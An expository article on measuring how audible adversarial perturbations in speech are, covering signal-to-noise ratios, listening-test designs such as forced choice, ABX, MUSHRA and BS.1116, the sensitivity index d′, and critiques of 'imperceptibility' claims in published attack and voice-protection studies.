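# How audible adversarial perturbations in speech are, and how to measure it

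## What does it mean for an adversarial perturbation in speech to be audible?

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal that someone computes and adds to a recording so that a machine gets the recording wrong. The machine may be a speech recogniser, which turns talk into text, a speaker-recognition system, which matches a voice to a person, or a voice-cloning program, which learns to imitate someone from samples. In the usual notation

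x' = x + δ

x is the original recording, or carrier speech, δ is the perturbation, and x' is the recording that people and machines receive afterwards.

Someone can add a perturbation δ to a voicemail that says "I'm running late, start dinner without me" so that the caller's family still hears that sentence, but the phone's automatic transcript shows a different one. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) did this to 1,000 recordings of read English and got the transcript they had chosen every time. They also required that people be unable to tell the perturbed recording x' from the original x.

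Attackers care about that requirement because people are often within earshot. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, point out that if ordinary people can tell the altered recording from the clean one, they will probably discard the altered one before it reaches the machine. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a home attack in which a voicemail or television advertisement carries a hidden command to a smart speaker, such as one to unlock a security system, while someone who must not become suspicious is in the room.

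Other people perturb their own voices. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, built a tool for callers that aims to make an eavesdropper's automatic transcription fail while the person at the other end still understands. According to the paper, most earlier methods left harsh noise that made the words hard to follow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, address voice cloning. A speaker treats recordings before posting them, so that a program trained on them produces a poor copy of the voice. These users have a more obvious reason than attackers to keep the perturbation quiet, because they want people to listen to their speech.

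### Samples, spectrum and decibels

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a recorder measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is called a sample, and its value is the amplitude at that instant, commonly on a scale from −1 to 1. The two common sampling rates for speech are 16,000 samples a second for broadband and 8,000 for narrowband (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021, *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*). Adding the perturbation δ to the speech x means adding each sample of δ to the matching sample of x. If the speech sample is 0.300 and the perturbation sample is 0.004, the new sample is 0.304.

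Any short stretch of sound is a sum of pure tones, and its spectrum gives the strength of the tone at each frequency, in hertz (cycles per second). Speech changes quickly, so analysts compute the spectrum over short overlapping windows and set the results side by side as a spectrogram. Qin and colleagues used windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second.

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a file with 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. People hear from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz, which includes almost every frequency a perturbation in such a file can have. If listeners don't hear the perturbation, either it is very weak or the speech covers it, an effect called masking.

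The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio of two powers on a logarithmic scale, where the power of a signal is the average of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio applies this to speech and perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀ (speech power ÷ perturbation power)

Every 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by ten, and every 3 dB roughly doubles it. A ratio of 27 dB is therefore 10^(27/10), or about 501. The same result follows approximately from 30 dB, which is a ratio of 1,000, because taking off 3 dB halves it to 500. The perturbation thus carries about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the perturbation's typical amplitude is about 1/22 that of the speech.

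| SNR | Perturbation energy, as a share of speech energy | Perturbation amplitude, as a share of speech amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 7 dB | 1/5 | 1/2.2 |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 1/3.2 |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| 27 dB | 1/500 | 1/22 |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

*TransferBreaker* (2026) held about four hours of perturbed Polish speech to exactly 27 dB and describes the result as a steady background hiss, perhaps faintly audible in pauses. The 27 dB is an average over the recording, and it doesn't hold in the pauses, where the speech drops away but the hiss stays at the same level.

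Some papers use the same scale with the sign reversed. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured the level of the perturbation relative to the speech, so a quieter perturbation gets a more negative number. They granted that the measure might be imperfect, but assumed that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible. That is surely true at some level, but the assumption doesn't specify which level or define "imperceptible".

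### Five claims under one word

Writers on adversarial audio use "imperceptible" for at least five different claims:

1. Listeners cannot detect the change: they cannot tell x' from x.
2. Listeners hear the change, but it does not annoy them or spoil the recording.
3. Listeners can still make out the words.
4. The voice still sounds like the same person.
5. Listeners suspect nothing, because they take whatever they hear for ordinary noise.

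Undetectability is the strongest of these. If a listener cannot tell x' from x, then the quality, words and voice are unchanged for that listener, and the perturbation gives no new reason for suspicion. None of these other properties implies that the perturbation is undetectable.

For example, a woman records a twenty-second message for her brother in a quiet kitchen and runs it through a protection tool, which adds a soft, even hiss. The hiss is obvious when the recording is played next to the original, so the change is detectable. But the other four claims hold for her brother, who hears only the treated version: he follows every word, recognizes her voice, doesn't mind the noise, and assumes it came from her phone. If she sends the same file to a publisher as a sample of her audiobook narration, the hiss becomes annoying, and a sound engineer will wonder where it came from. A different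 tool might rebuild the message with no hiss but a slightly altered timbre. Her brother would then find the recording clean and clear but wouldn't recognize her voice.

In a listening study for *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) played several kinds of perturbed speech to 25 colleagues and friends. One kind relied on masking and had an average SNR of about 7 dB, so the perturbation carried a fifth of the energy of the speech. Listeners called these recordings clean 36% of the time, against 82% for untouched originals. They judged them identical to the original 44% of the time, against 90% when the two recordings really were the same. Asked to pick the original from a pair, they succeeded 80% of the time. Everyone who transcribed the speech got it right, but each person transcribed only one of five versions,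 so roughly five people tested each version. The speech therefore remained intelligible, but most listeners could detect the perturbation. The study did not ask whether the voice still sounded like the same person.

Some perturbations are meant to carry a hidden phrase, which complicates the question of intelligibility. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) surveyed 25 people on each of six recordings. They were asked first whether anything sounded abnormal, then whether they could hear any words, and finally which of eight phrases was hidden in the recording. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people picked the right phrase. The paper concludes that the examples "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable", but these two claims conflict, because listeners who describe a sound as noise have noticed it.

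Listeners can notice an added voice far more often than they understand it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) mixed quiet spoken words, rather than a computed signal, into the sound of videos and asked 16 people what they heard. At one volume setting, listeners noticed the added voice in 69.6% of ratings and understood all of its words in 4.3%.

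Some recent authors now say openly that they mean one of the weaker claims. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues say that their perturbations should be harmless and leave the recording usable, but that the protected audio need not be indistinguishable from the original. Their 36 volunteers gave protected speech a mean opinion score (an average quality rating, here out of 5) of 3.52, against 4.79 for the originals. The gap far exceeds the margins of error, so people plainly heard something. Yet the appendix ends by saying that the noise "bypasses human auditory detection". *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) is more consistent. It disclaims "true imperceptibility", reports a score of 3.01 and likens the noise to that of a café or a street. Both papers treat 3 as the lowest score listeners will accept, which is a standard for annoyance, not detection. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*,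 keeps "imperceptible" in the subtitle but requires that protected speech be unobtrusive, intelligible and usable, and offers computed scores as evidence rather than listeners' answers.

*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) protects speech with audible background noise, at an SNR between 10 and 20 dB, rather than trying to make the perturbation undetectable. It matches the noise to the scene, such as airport noise for a recording made in an airport or traffic noise for one made in a street. The method therefore depends on listeners finding the noise unremarkable.

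This may be the claim that matters most for security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Being hard to distinguish often helped, but an input that looked or sounded normal was usually enough. Travers and colleagues call a recording plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs for a given use think it could have come from an innocent source, such as a noisy phone line. Plausibility depends heavily on that use. A command hidden in a song might pass on the radio, but a bank expects a customer's voice. When Travers and colleagues played songs of this kind to minimally trained online workers as attempts at voice authentication, the workers flagged 93.7% of them as abnormal. *SirenAttack* (2019) made the same distinction in its questionnaire, which asked listeners whether a spoken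 command sounded noisy and, if it did, whether they blamed the loudspeaker, the recording itself or something else.

### Listening with and without the original

How audible a perturbation is depends a good deal on whether the listener has the original recording to compare against. Qin and colleagues tested the same masked perturbations in three tasks. Each of their 80 online listeners did one task, wearing headphones and free to replay the audio.

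When listeners heard one recording at a time, they called 23% of the perturbed recordings and 19% of the clean ones noisy, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they heard both versions and chose the one that sounded more natural, they picked the clean one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked whether two recordings were identical, they said yes for 76% of the pairs that contained a perturbation and 85% of the pairs that played one file twice. The paired tasks therefore show a modest audible effect that the first task did not detect. Because listeners reported a difference between identical files 15% of the time, any raw detection rate has to be compared with the rate of such false reports.

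Listeners who don't hear the original may still compare a recording with the others in the test. In a follow-up with much louder perturbations, people heard noise in 6% of the clean recordings, down from 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy examples made the clean ones easier to recognise.

Outside the laboratory, a person who receives a voicemail or a stranger who plays a protected clip online has no original to compare it with. The speaker who made the clip does have the original and will be the harshest judge. A fraud investigator at a bank falls between these cases, with no original but a good idea of how ordinary calls sound. A study that gives listeners no original can therefore support claims about annoyance and suspicion, but it must include the original to support a claim that nobody can detect the change.

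Even then, the result covers only the people and conditions tested. Travers and colleagues argue that nobody can verify imperceptibility in general, because a proof would have to account for listeners' training, equipment, volume, hearing sensitivity and background noise. Gilmer and colleagues add how much time a person has to decide and whether they are motivated to find a difference. This is a fair objection to calling a perturbation "imperceptible" without qualification, but it has less force against a narrower claim, such as that these listeners, on headphones and with the original available, did no better than chance.

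Sang and Liu complain that the field has no unified measure of speech perturbations that agrees with human perception. Researchers use four kinds of measurement. Listening tests ask people how audible the perturbation is. Energy measures, such as SNR, compare the size of the perturbation with the size of the speech. Quality models, such as PESQ and ViSQOL, estimate the rating listeners would give. Embedding measures use a neural network to turn the original and perturbed recordings into lists of numbers and calculate how close the two lists are, usually to check whether the voice still matches the original speaker's.

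## How can listeners be tested for whether they hear it?

Anyone who runs a listening test has to decide what to play, what to ask and how to score the answers. Each choice affects whether a perturbation comes out as audible. These are the usual designs:

| Design | What the listener does | Claim it tests | Score from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Hears one recording and says whether it is noisy | Detectability without the original, or suspicion | Depends on the listener |
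| Same/different | Hears two recordings and says whether they are identical | Detectability | Depends on the listener |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Hears the original and the perturbed version in random order and picks one, such as the original | Detectability | 50% |
| ABX | Hears A, then B, and says which of them X repeats | Detectability | 50% |
| Mean opinion score (MOS) | Rates one recording from 1 to 5 | Annoyance | None |
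| MUSHRA | Rates several versions from 0 to 100 against the known original | Annoyance | None |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | Intelligibility | Near 0% |

These designs test whether the voice still sounds like the same person only if the experimenter changes the question, for example by playing two recordings and asking whether the same person is speaking in both.

### Yes or no

Whether people call a recording noisy depends on what they hear and on how much noise they think is worth mentioning. Psychologists call the second influence response bias. For example, a sound engineer and a commuter may hear the same faint hiss, but only the engineer reports it.

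An experimenter can separate it from hearing by mixing in clean recordings. The hit rate H is the share of perturbed recordings that listeners call noisy, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean ones they call noisy. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Listeners who readily report hearing something wrong have a high H but also a high F, and the two largely cancel. A d′ of 0 means listeners cannot tell the two kinds of recording apart.

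In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, listeners rejected 18% of the original recordings, 64% of those with perturbations that relied on masking, and 86% of those with perturbations limited only in overall size. Pooling all listeners' answers gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the perturbations that relied on masking and 2.0 for those limited only in size.

Calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, which some perturbation studies don't report. *SirenAttack* recruited 200 native English speakers online and had each listen to 20 clean and 20 perturbed one-word commands. The perturbed commands seemed "a little noisy" to 38.5% of participants and "noisy" to another 10.5%, but the paper gives no figure for the clean ones. If 49% also heard noise in the clean commands, d′ would be 0, whereas if only 5% did, it would be about 1.6 and the perturbation would be easy to hear.

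The same questionnaire is better evidence of whether listeners became suspicious. Only 7% of participants both heard noise and attributed it to the recording itself. This supports calling the attack stealthy, but not the paper's stronger claim that the perturbed audio is indistinguishable from the original.

### Comparing two recordings

Same/different tests let listeners compare two recordings directly, but response bias remains because listeners must decide how large a difference has to be before they report it. The experimenter therefore has to include pairs that play the same file twice, as Ettenhofer and colleagues did.

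Two-alternative forced choice removes most of the bias. The listener knows that one recording is the original and the other is perturbed, and has to say which is which, so a person who is reluctant to report noise can't answer that there is none. Some people favour the first recording or the left-hand button, but if the experimenter randomises the order, this habit produces about as many right answers as wrong ones.

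Guessing alone gives 50% correct, so the raw percentage exaggerates how often people hear the perturbation. Suppose a listener truly hears it on a share h of trials and tosses a mental coin on the rest. The proportion correct is then

p = h + (1 − h)/2

and solving for h gives the guess-corrected detection rate, 2p − 1. At 80% correct, the listener heard the perturbation on 60% of trials.

The coin-toss model assumes that people either hear the perturbation or don't. The d′ model allows for degrees. It treats each recording as producing an impression of noisiness that varies from one hearing to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average impression is d′ higher for the perturbed recording. The listener picks whichever recording seemed noisier, and is right whenever the difference between the two impressions has the correct sign. That difference has an average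 of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two impressions add. It follows that

d′ = √2 · z(p)

| Correct answers | Guess-corrected detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.19 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.81 |

In principle, d′ should be the same whichever design the experimenter uses. It was nearly the same for the masked perturbations of Ettenhofer and colleagues. Listeners picked the original 80% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.2, and the yes/no question gave 1.3.

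For the perturbations kept small in size, listeners again picked the original 80% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.2, but the yes/no question gave 2.0. Nobody called any of these pairs identical. With only 50 answers per question, some of this may be chance, but the listeners who chose the wrong recording probably still heard a difference. Someone who has never heard this kind of perturbation could mistake a slight roughness for a feature of the original.

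ABX avoids this problem because the listener only has to match X to A or B, and needn't know which is the original or what the damage sounds like. However, it demands more of the listener's memory, which has to hold three sounds. Someone with a d′ of 1 would score 76% in a two-alternative forced choice but only about 58% to 60% in ABX, depending on how they compare the sounds. A score of 60% in ABX therefore indicates a much more audible perturbation than 60% in a forced choice, and the formula with √2 doesn't apply to ABX.

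### Why a score near chance proves little

Suppose a panel gives 20 forced-choice answers, each between two options, and gets 12 right. People who only guess get 15 or more right about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time, so the panel needed 15 to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Its score of 12 is consistent with guessing, but that doesn't show that the perturbation is inaudible.

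But a panel whose true rate of correct answers is 60% would reach 15 in only about one test in eight. The other seven would miss a perturbation that people sometimes hear.

A claim of inaudibility needs a different calculation. No finite test can show that the true rate is exactly 50%, so the experimenter picks a limit that is low enough not to matter and tries to show that the true rate is below it. Take a limit of 55%, which corresponds to hearing the perturbation on one trial in ten. The number of trials needed is roughly

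n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 618

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false claim to 5% in a one-sided test. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of success if listeners are guessing. The 0.25 is the variance of one right-or-wrong answer at chance, and the 0.05 is the gap between 50% and 55%.

In a test of 620 trials, the experimenter can claim that listeners' true rate of correct answers is below 55% if they get 320 or fewer right. A looser limit of 60% requires about 155 trials, and a limit of 52% requires nearly 3,900. Ettenhofer and colleagues collected 50 answers for each kind of perturbation. Even if 25 had been right, a true rate of around 62% would still have been plausible.

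The calculation also treats every answer as independent, although the answers usually come from a few people who each hear many recordings. If one listener in ten hears the perturbation every time and the other nine guess, the average score is 55%. That one listener may matter more than the average to an attacker who plays a recording to a crowded room.

Experimenters should therefore look at each listener's score, bearing in mind that a high score may be luck. If 31 people each do 20 trials and all of them guess, there is a 48% chance that at least one will get 15 or more right. Retesting the high scorers would show whether they were lucky. Experimenters should also look at the scores for each recording, since a perturbation may be inaudible in nine clips and obvious in the tenth.

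Even 620 trials can't show that a perturbation is inaudible if the listeners weren't paying attention or had the volume too low. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telephone and broadcasting standards, addresses this problem in *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), usually known as BS.1116. BS.1116 requires evidence that the test could have revealed a difference before anyone accepts a finding of no difference.

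One way to get this evidence is to include extra recordings, called anchors, with faults that experts can hear and untrained people can't. If the panel identifies the anchors but can't tell the test recordings from the originals, the finding counts as evidence of "true transparency". If any listener misses the anchors, the ITU wants the experiment repeated with that listener replaced.

The choice of speech can also affect whether listeners hear a perturbation. BS.1116 calls for "critical material", recordings that are likely to expose the fault. For a steady hiss, that would include speech with pauses. A test that used only loud, continuous speech could miss a hiss that listeners would easily notice between sentences.

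### Rating scales

BS.1116 also specifies how listeners grade what they hear. The listener can switch freely between three recordings, A, B and C. A is the known original. B and C are a second copy of the original and the version under test, in random order. The listener compares B and C with A and grades each one: 5 for imperceptible, 4 for perceptible but not annoying, 3 for slightly annoying, 2 for annoying and 1 for very annoying.

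This method measures both detectability and annoyance. The experimenter subtracts the hidden original's grade from the test version's grade, and the average difference is close to zero for a listener who is guessing. Because listeners know that one of the two is the original, the subtraction removes most of the effect of a habit of grading harshly.

MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", comes from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or BS.1534. The listener hears the original, labelled as such, and uses sliders to rate up to 12 unlabelled versions from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent). These versions include the original again and two anchors, one without frequencies above 3,500 Hz and one without frequencies above 7,000 Hz.

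The two procedures suit different sizes of fault because the size changes what the listener finds difficult. When a fault is very small, the hard part is detecting it, so BS.1116 presents one processed recording at a time and uses a hidden copy of the original to check whether the listener has heard the fault.

When every version is plainly damaged, listeners can easily hear the damage, but it is harder for them to decide whether a hiss is worse than a warble. Two versions can both sound very different from the original but quite similar to each other, so a listener who compares each only with the original may not notice which is better. MUSHRA lets listeners compare the versions directly with each other. The ITU says that BS.1116 is poor at separating versions near the bottom of its scale.

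MUSHRA is the weaker method when recordings sound close to the original. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and the ITU warns that a test may be invalid if most fall between 80 and 100. MUSHRA's rules exclude listeners who rate the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of items, so a listener who gives the original 91 every time can stay on the panel. A perturbed recording that scores 91 may therefore sound the same as the original or different from it.

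The standard anchors are also poorly suited to speech files. In a file with 16,000 samples a second, the 7,000 Hz anchor loses only the top eighth of the frequency range. With 8,000 samples a second, that anchor is identical to the original. The ITU says anchors can affect the results and should preferably resemble the faults under test. For a hissy perturbation, that suggests including an anchor made by adding random noise to the original at a known SNR.

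Mean opinion score (MOS) tests are simpler and can follow the ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (P.800, 1996). People usually hear one recording at a time and rate it excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1). Without the original, they judge it against the other recordings in the session and how they expect speech to sound. A person who is used to phone calls may hear a faint hiss and still choose "excellent". Equal scores for clean and perturbed speech therefore suggest that the perturbation doesn't bother people, but don't show whether they heard it.

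P.800 also includes a comparison method, in which listeners hear two recordings and rate the second as better or worse than the first. This method is more sensitive to small changes, although listeners can still answer that the two are about the same.

### Making out the words

Transcription is a good test of whether the original speech is still intelligible. The *SirenAttack* participants chose the command they had heard from a list of ten, and were right for 93.5% of the clean commands and 92.0% of the perturbed ones. No participant heard a perturbed command as the word the attack had made the machine report. Listeners could score this high even with a good deal of audible noise, because single common words from a short list are easy to recognise.

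Researchers also use transcription as evidence that people can't understand a hidden message, but it is much less convincing for this purpose. To transcribe a phrase, a listener must recognise the words and be confident enough to write them down. Someone who catches half the phrase, or only realises that somebody is speaking, may write nothing.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested how much listeners hear that a transcription task fails to detect. They used commands that sounded like garbled noise but a speech recogniser could still decode. The method for making these commands strips out features of speech that people rely on and the recogniser doesn't, rather than adding a small perturbation to clean speech. An earlier team had asked listeners to transcribe such commands, and none succeeded.

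Lepori and Firestone ran five online experiments with 100 recruits each. In one, people heard a garbled phrase played forwards and backwards, and picked the version that contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time. When people heard single clips and labelled each as speech or not, accuracy fell to 62.2%.

More than half of that drop comes from the change of design. Listeners labelled 63.0% of the forward clips and 61.5% of the backward ones correctly, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. With the same d′, they would get about 67% correct in a forced choice.

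Other experiments tested whether people understood the speech. People heard a well-known phrase without its last word, such as "laughter is the best", and chose between "medicine" and a word from another phrase. They were right 67.6% of the time. Seeing the options might have helped them decode the sound, so the next experiment hid the options until the clip finished. Accuracy was 67.8%, or 69.8% on trials where people played the clip only once. In the last experiment, people heard simple arithmetic problems such as "six minus two" and chose the correct answer from two options 64.6% of the time.

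Lepori and Firestone seem to overstate the result when they take the sums as evidence that people understood most or all of the words. A listener who catches only "six minus" can reject eight as the answer, and the guess-corrected rate is just 29%. But a test that had put comprehension at zero clearly missed some of it, and studies that rely on failed transcription to show that a message is hidden could miss it too.

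The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* falls between transcription and forced choice. The perturbations were added to four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, and listeners learned a little more before each of three questions. At first, 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, depending on the clip. One person compared the sound to a bad Skype connection, and another thought there were birds in the background. Nobody reported the hidden phrase even after learning that the clip contained a voice, and few picked it from a list of eight options.

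The paper reports no answers for clean clips, so the abnormality figures have no false-alarm rate to be compared with and can't show by themselves how well listeners detect the perturbation. Pooling the answers to the last question gives 150 responses, of which 6 were right, 40 were wrong and 104 were "not sure". When listeners named a phrase, they were right 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight.

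This is fairly good evidence that those 46 had not understood the phrase. The 104 refusals to answer are harder to interpret, because Lepori and Firestone's listeners often knew more than they could put into words. Making everyone choose an answer would have helped show what those 104 had heard.

The paper also cites an earlier survey about commands hidden in songs, in which 2.2% of listeners noticed that the lyrics had changed and about 65% noticed abnormal noise. The researchers could have reported the attack as almost undetectable or plainly audible, depending on which question they chose.

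### Equipment, attention and hearing

BS.1116 sets playback at 78 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies). If speech averages that level, a perturbation with an SNR of 27 dB plays at roughly 51 dBA, which is easy to hear during a pause in a quiet room. If someone plays the same file on a phone at 55 dBA, the perturbation drops to about 28 dBA, and the background noise in an ordinary room may mask it. A report that a perturbation is inaudible therefore needs to include the playback level. In MUSHRA tests, listeners may adjust the volume by at most 4 dB, but not during an item, so they can't turn it up just for the pauses.

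Some faults are easier to hear on headphones and others on loudspeakers, so the ITU doesn't treat headphones as the stricter choice in every case, even though they reduce the room's influence. BS.1116 recommends a trial run to find out which makes the faults clearer.

Researchers give up most of this control in online studies. Ettenhofer and colleagues let people answer on a phone or computer wherever they liked. About two-thirds used headphones, and 88% described their surroundings as mostly or completely silent. The audio player also showed a small picture of each waveform, so people could have seen some differences.

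The ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), or P.808, gives rules for online tests in which people use their own devices in their own surroundings. The ITU describes these as a complement to laboratory tests. These tests have an advantage for measuring annoyance, because most people will hear a voicemail or an online clip under similar conditions.

Careless online testing of detectability biases the results towards inaudibility. Listeners who are distracted or have a broken earphone guess in a forced-choice test, which pulls the score towards 50%. A score above chance is all the more convincing despite this, but if listeners don't beat chance, the experimenter has to rule out poor conditions before concluding that the perturbation is inaudible.

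Lepori and Firestone screened their recruits by playing Bach and asking what kind of sound it was. In the first experiment, people also had to press a particular button when an occasional beep played during the main task. Only 56 of the 100 recruits remained in that experiment's analysis, although an average of 77% passed across all five experiments. These checks catch people who can't hear the audio at all or who ignore instructions. A study of faint perturbations would also need to check whether people can hear faint noise.

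Training listeners makes a test stricter. BS.1116 calls for expert listeners and lets them study the faults beforehand, ideally with all the recordings they will later grade, and discuss what they hear with each other. Sessions last no more than 20 to 30 minutes, because tired listeners miss faults. Ettenhofer and colleagues instead tried to avoid training listeners, so they put the questions that might teach people what a perturbation sounds like late in the survey.

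Untrained and expert panels are both defensible, depending on the claim. Untrained people are the right panel for a claim about strangers who hear a clip once. A claim that nobody can detect the perturbation should be tested on the people most likely to detect it. The ITU says that results from its expert panels are not primarily meant to describe the general public.

Hearing varies too, especially at high frequencies, where it usually declines with age. BS.1534 calls for listeners with normal hearing, and BS.1116 suggests hearing tests as one way to select them. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 72% of the listeners were between 21 and 30, which the researchers consider an advantage because young people are more likely to hear any perturbation present. The *SirenAttack* participants were between 18 and 40. Older listeners might miss a faint hiss near 8,000 Hz that either of these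 groups would notice.

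## How well do amplitude and signal-to-noise ratio predict what people hear?

Listening tests take time and volunteers, so many researchers judge whether a perturbation is audible by its size instead. They limit the size in advance or report it afterwards, and treat a small enough size as evidence that people won't hear the perturbation.

The common measures can give quite different impressions of the same sound. Take a ten-second recording at 16,000 samples a second, with eight seconds of speech and two seconds of pauses. The speech's root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, which is the square root of its power, is 0.1, and its largest sample is 0.8. The pauses contain only a faint background with an RMS of 0.001. Someone adds a steady hiss with an RMS of 0.004 and a largest sample of 0.016.

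| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | Largest change to any sample | 0.016 |
| ℓ2 norm | Square root of the sum of all the squared changes | 1.6 |
| Peak-level difference | Largest sample of the perturbation relative to the largest sample of the recording | −34 dB |
| Mean-level difference | Average absolute sample of the perturbation relative to that of the recording | about −25 dB |
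| SNR | Power of the recording relative to the power of the perturbation | 27 dB |
| Segmental SNR | Average of the SNRs of many short frames | 20 dB |

### What each measure ignores

Researchers borrowed the ℓ∞ norm from work on images, where it is the largest change to any pixel. In audio, they often give it in the units of 16-bit samples, which range from −32,768 to 32,767. The 0.016 in the example is about 524 of these units. *WaveGuard* (2021) calls a limit of 500 "fairly perceptible" and lists limits of 100 and 400 in earlier work.

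The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any sample, so a single click can have the same value as a continuous hiss. It also ignores how loud the speech is. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, added one perturbation to many different recordings. When they limited it to 300 units, its peak averaged 32.3 dB below the peak of the speech, which implies that a typical recording peaked at about 12,400 units. In a recording that peaked at 3,000 units, the same perturbation would be only 20 dB below the peak of the speech.

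The ℓ2 norm measures total energy, so it grows with the length of the recording. If the hiss in the example lasted twice as long, its ℓ2 norm would rise from 1.6 to 2.3, but it would sound no louder. For any one recording, the ℓ2 norm and the SNR carry the same information, because the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ ÷ ‖δ‖₂).

The peak-level difference is the measure that Carlini and Wagner used in *Audio Adversarial Examples*:

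dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| ÷ max |xᵢ|)

The peak-level difference depends on only two samples, the largest in the perturbation and the largest in the speech. If every sample of the hiss were either 0.004 or −0.004, its energy would not change, but the difference would fall from −34 dB to −46 dB. Bumping the microphone can also improve the figure by raising the recording's peak.

Carlini and Wagner reported perturbations averaging −31 dB, with 95% of them between −15 and −45 dB. They compared the average to the difference in level between speech and the background noise of a quiet room. Neekhara and colleagues made the same comparison for −32 dB, which then became a benchmark for acceptable distortion. Both numbers are averages from the attacks, not thresholds from listening tests. The comparison is also weak evidence that the perturbations are inaudible, since people can hear the background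 noise of a quiet room when nobody is talking.

The mean-level difference uses every sample, so one thump has little effect on it. The table's figure of −25 dB assumes average absolute samples of about 0.07 in the speech and 0.0032 in the hiss. Like the SNR, the measure averages over the whole recording, so it can't show when the perturbation is exposed. All six measures also ignore the perturbation's frequency.

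### Noise in the pauses

While the person in the example is talking, the SNR is

20 · log₁₀(0.1 ÷ 0.004) ≈ 28 dB

and the hiss raises the total level by less than a hundredth of a decibel. In the pauses, the hiss competes only with the background:

20 · log₁₀(0.001 ÷ 0.004) ≈ −12 dB

In the pauses between sentences, the perturbation has 16 times the power of the background, so the total level rises by about 12 dB. A listener on headphones would probably notice a hiss there that the original doesn't have.

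The overall SNR of 27 dB doesn't reflect this because nearly all the recording's power comes from the speech. Even if pauses filled half of the ten seconds, the SNR would drop only to 25 dB.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, found signs of the same problem when they added perturbations to speech and music. Computed quality scores were higher for music in most cases. They think this is probably because energetic music covers the perturbation, whereas speech contains more silence.

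Segmental SNR is an attempt to give quiet moments more weight. The researcher cuts the recording into M short frames, often 20 to 30 milliseconds long, works out the SNR of each in decibels and averages the results:

SNRseg = (1/M) · Σ 10 · log₁₀(speech energy in frame ÷ perturbation energy in frame)

Averaging the SNR of each frame gives a silent frame as much weight as a loud one. In the example, 80% of the frames are at 28 dB and 20% are at −12 dB, so the average is 20 dB. That is 7 dB below the overall SNR because the noise in the pauses now lowers the score. But a louder hiss in a recording without pauses could also score 20 dB, so you can't tell from the average where the problem is. Many programs also skip silent frames or limit how low a frame can score. If a program skips the pauses in this example, the average rises to 28 dB.

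Segmental SNR has predicted listeners' opinions poorly. Engineers first designed it to judge speech coders, which compress speech for transmission, according to *A Single-Processor Approach to Speech Processing Pipeline of Bilateral Cochlear Implants* (2014). In *Reasons why Current Speech-Enhancement Algorithms do not Improve Speech Intelligibility*, Loizou and Kim (2011) report that neither overall nor segmental SNR correlates highly with quality or intelligibility when calculated directly from the samples.

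A version of SNR that first splits the sound into frequency bands predicts what people hear much better, with correlations of 0.85 for quality and 0.81 for intelligibility. Loizou and Kim attribute this to bands that match the ear's resolution and weights that reflect how much each band matters. The evidence comes from research on removing noise from speech, so it may not carry over fully to adversarial perturbations. *Dompteur* (2021) used segmental SNR as a proxy for the perceived quality of adversarial speech, but called it only a rough approximation and also ran a MUSHRA listening test.

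### Eighteen listeners and the −32 dB yardstick

In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested whether people can hear perturbations that meet the −32 dB yardstick. They used one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". For each command, they computed universal perturbations, each designed to work on any recording of that command.

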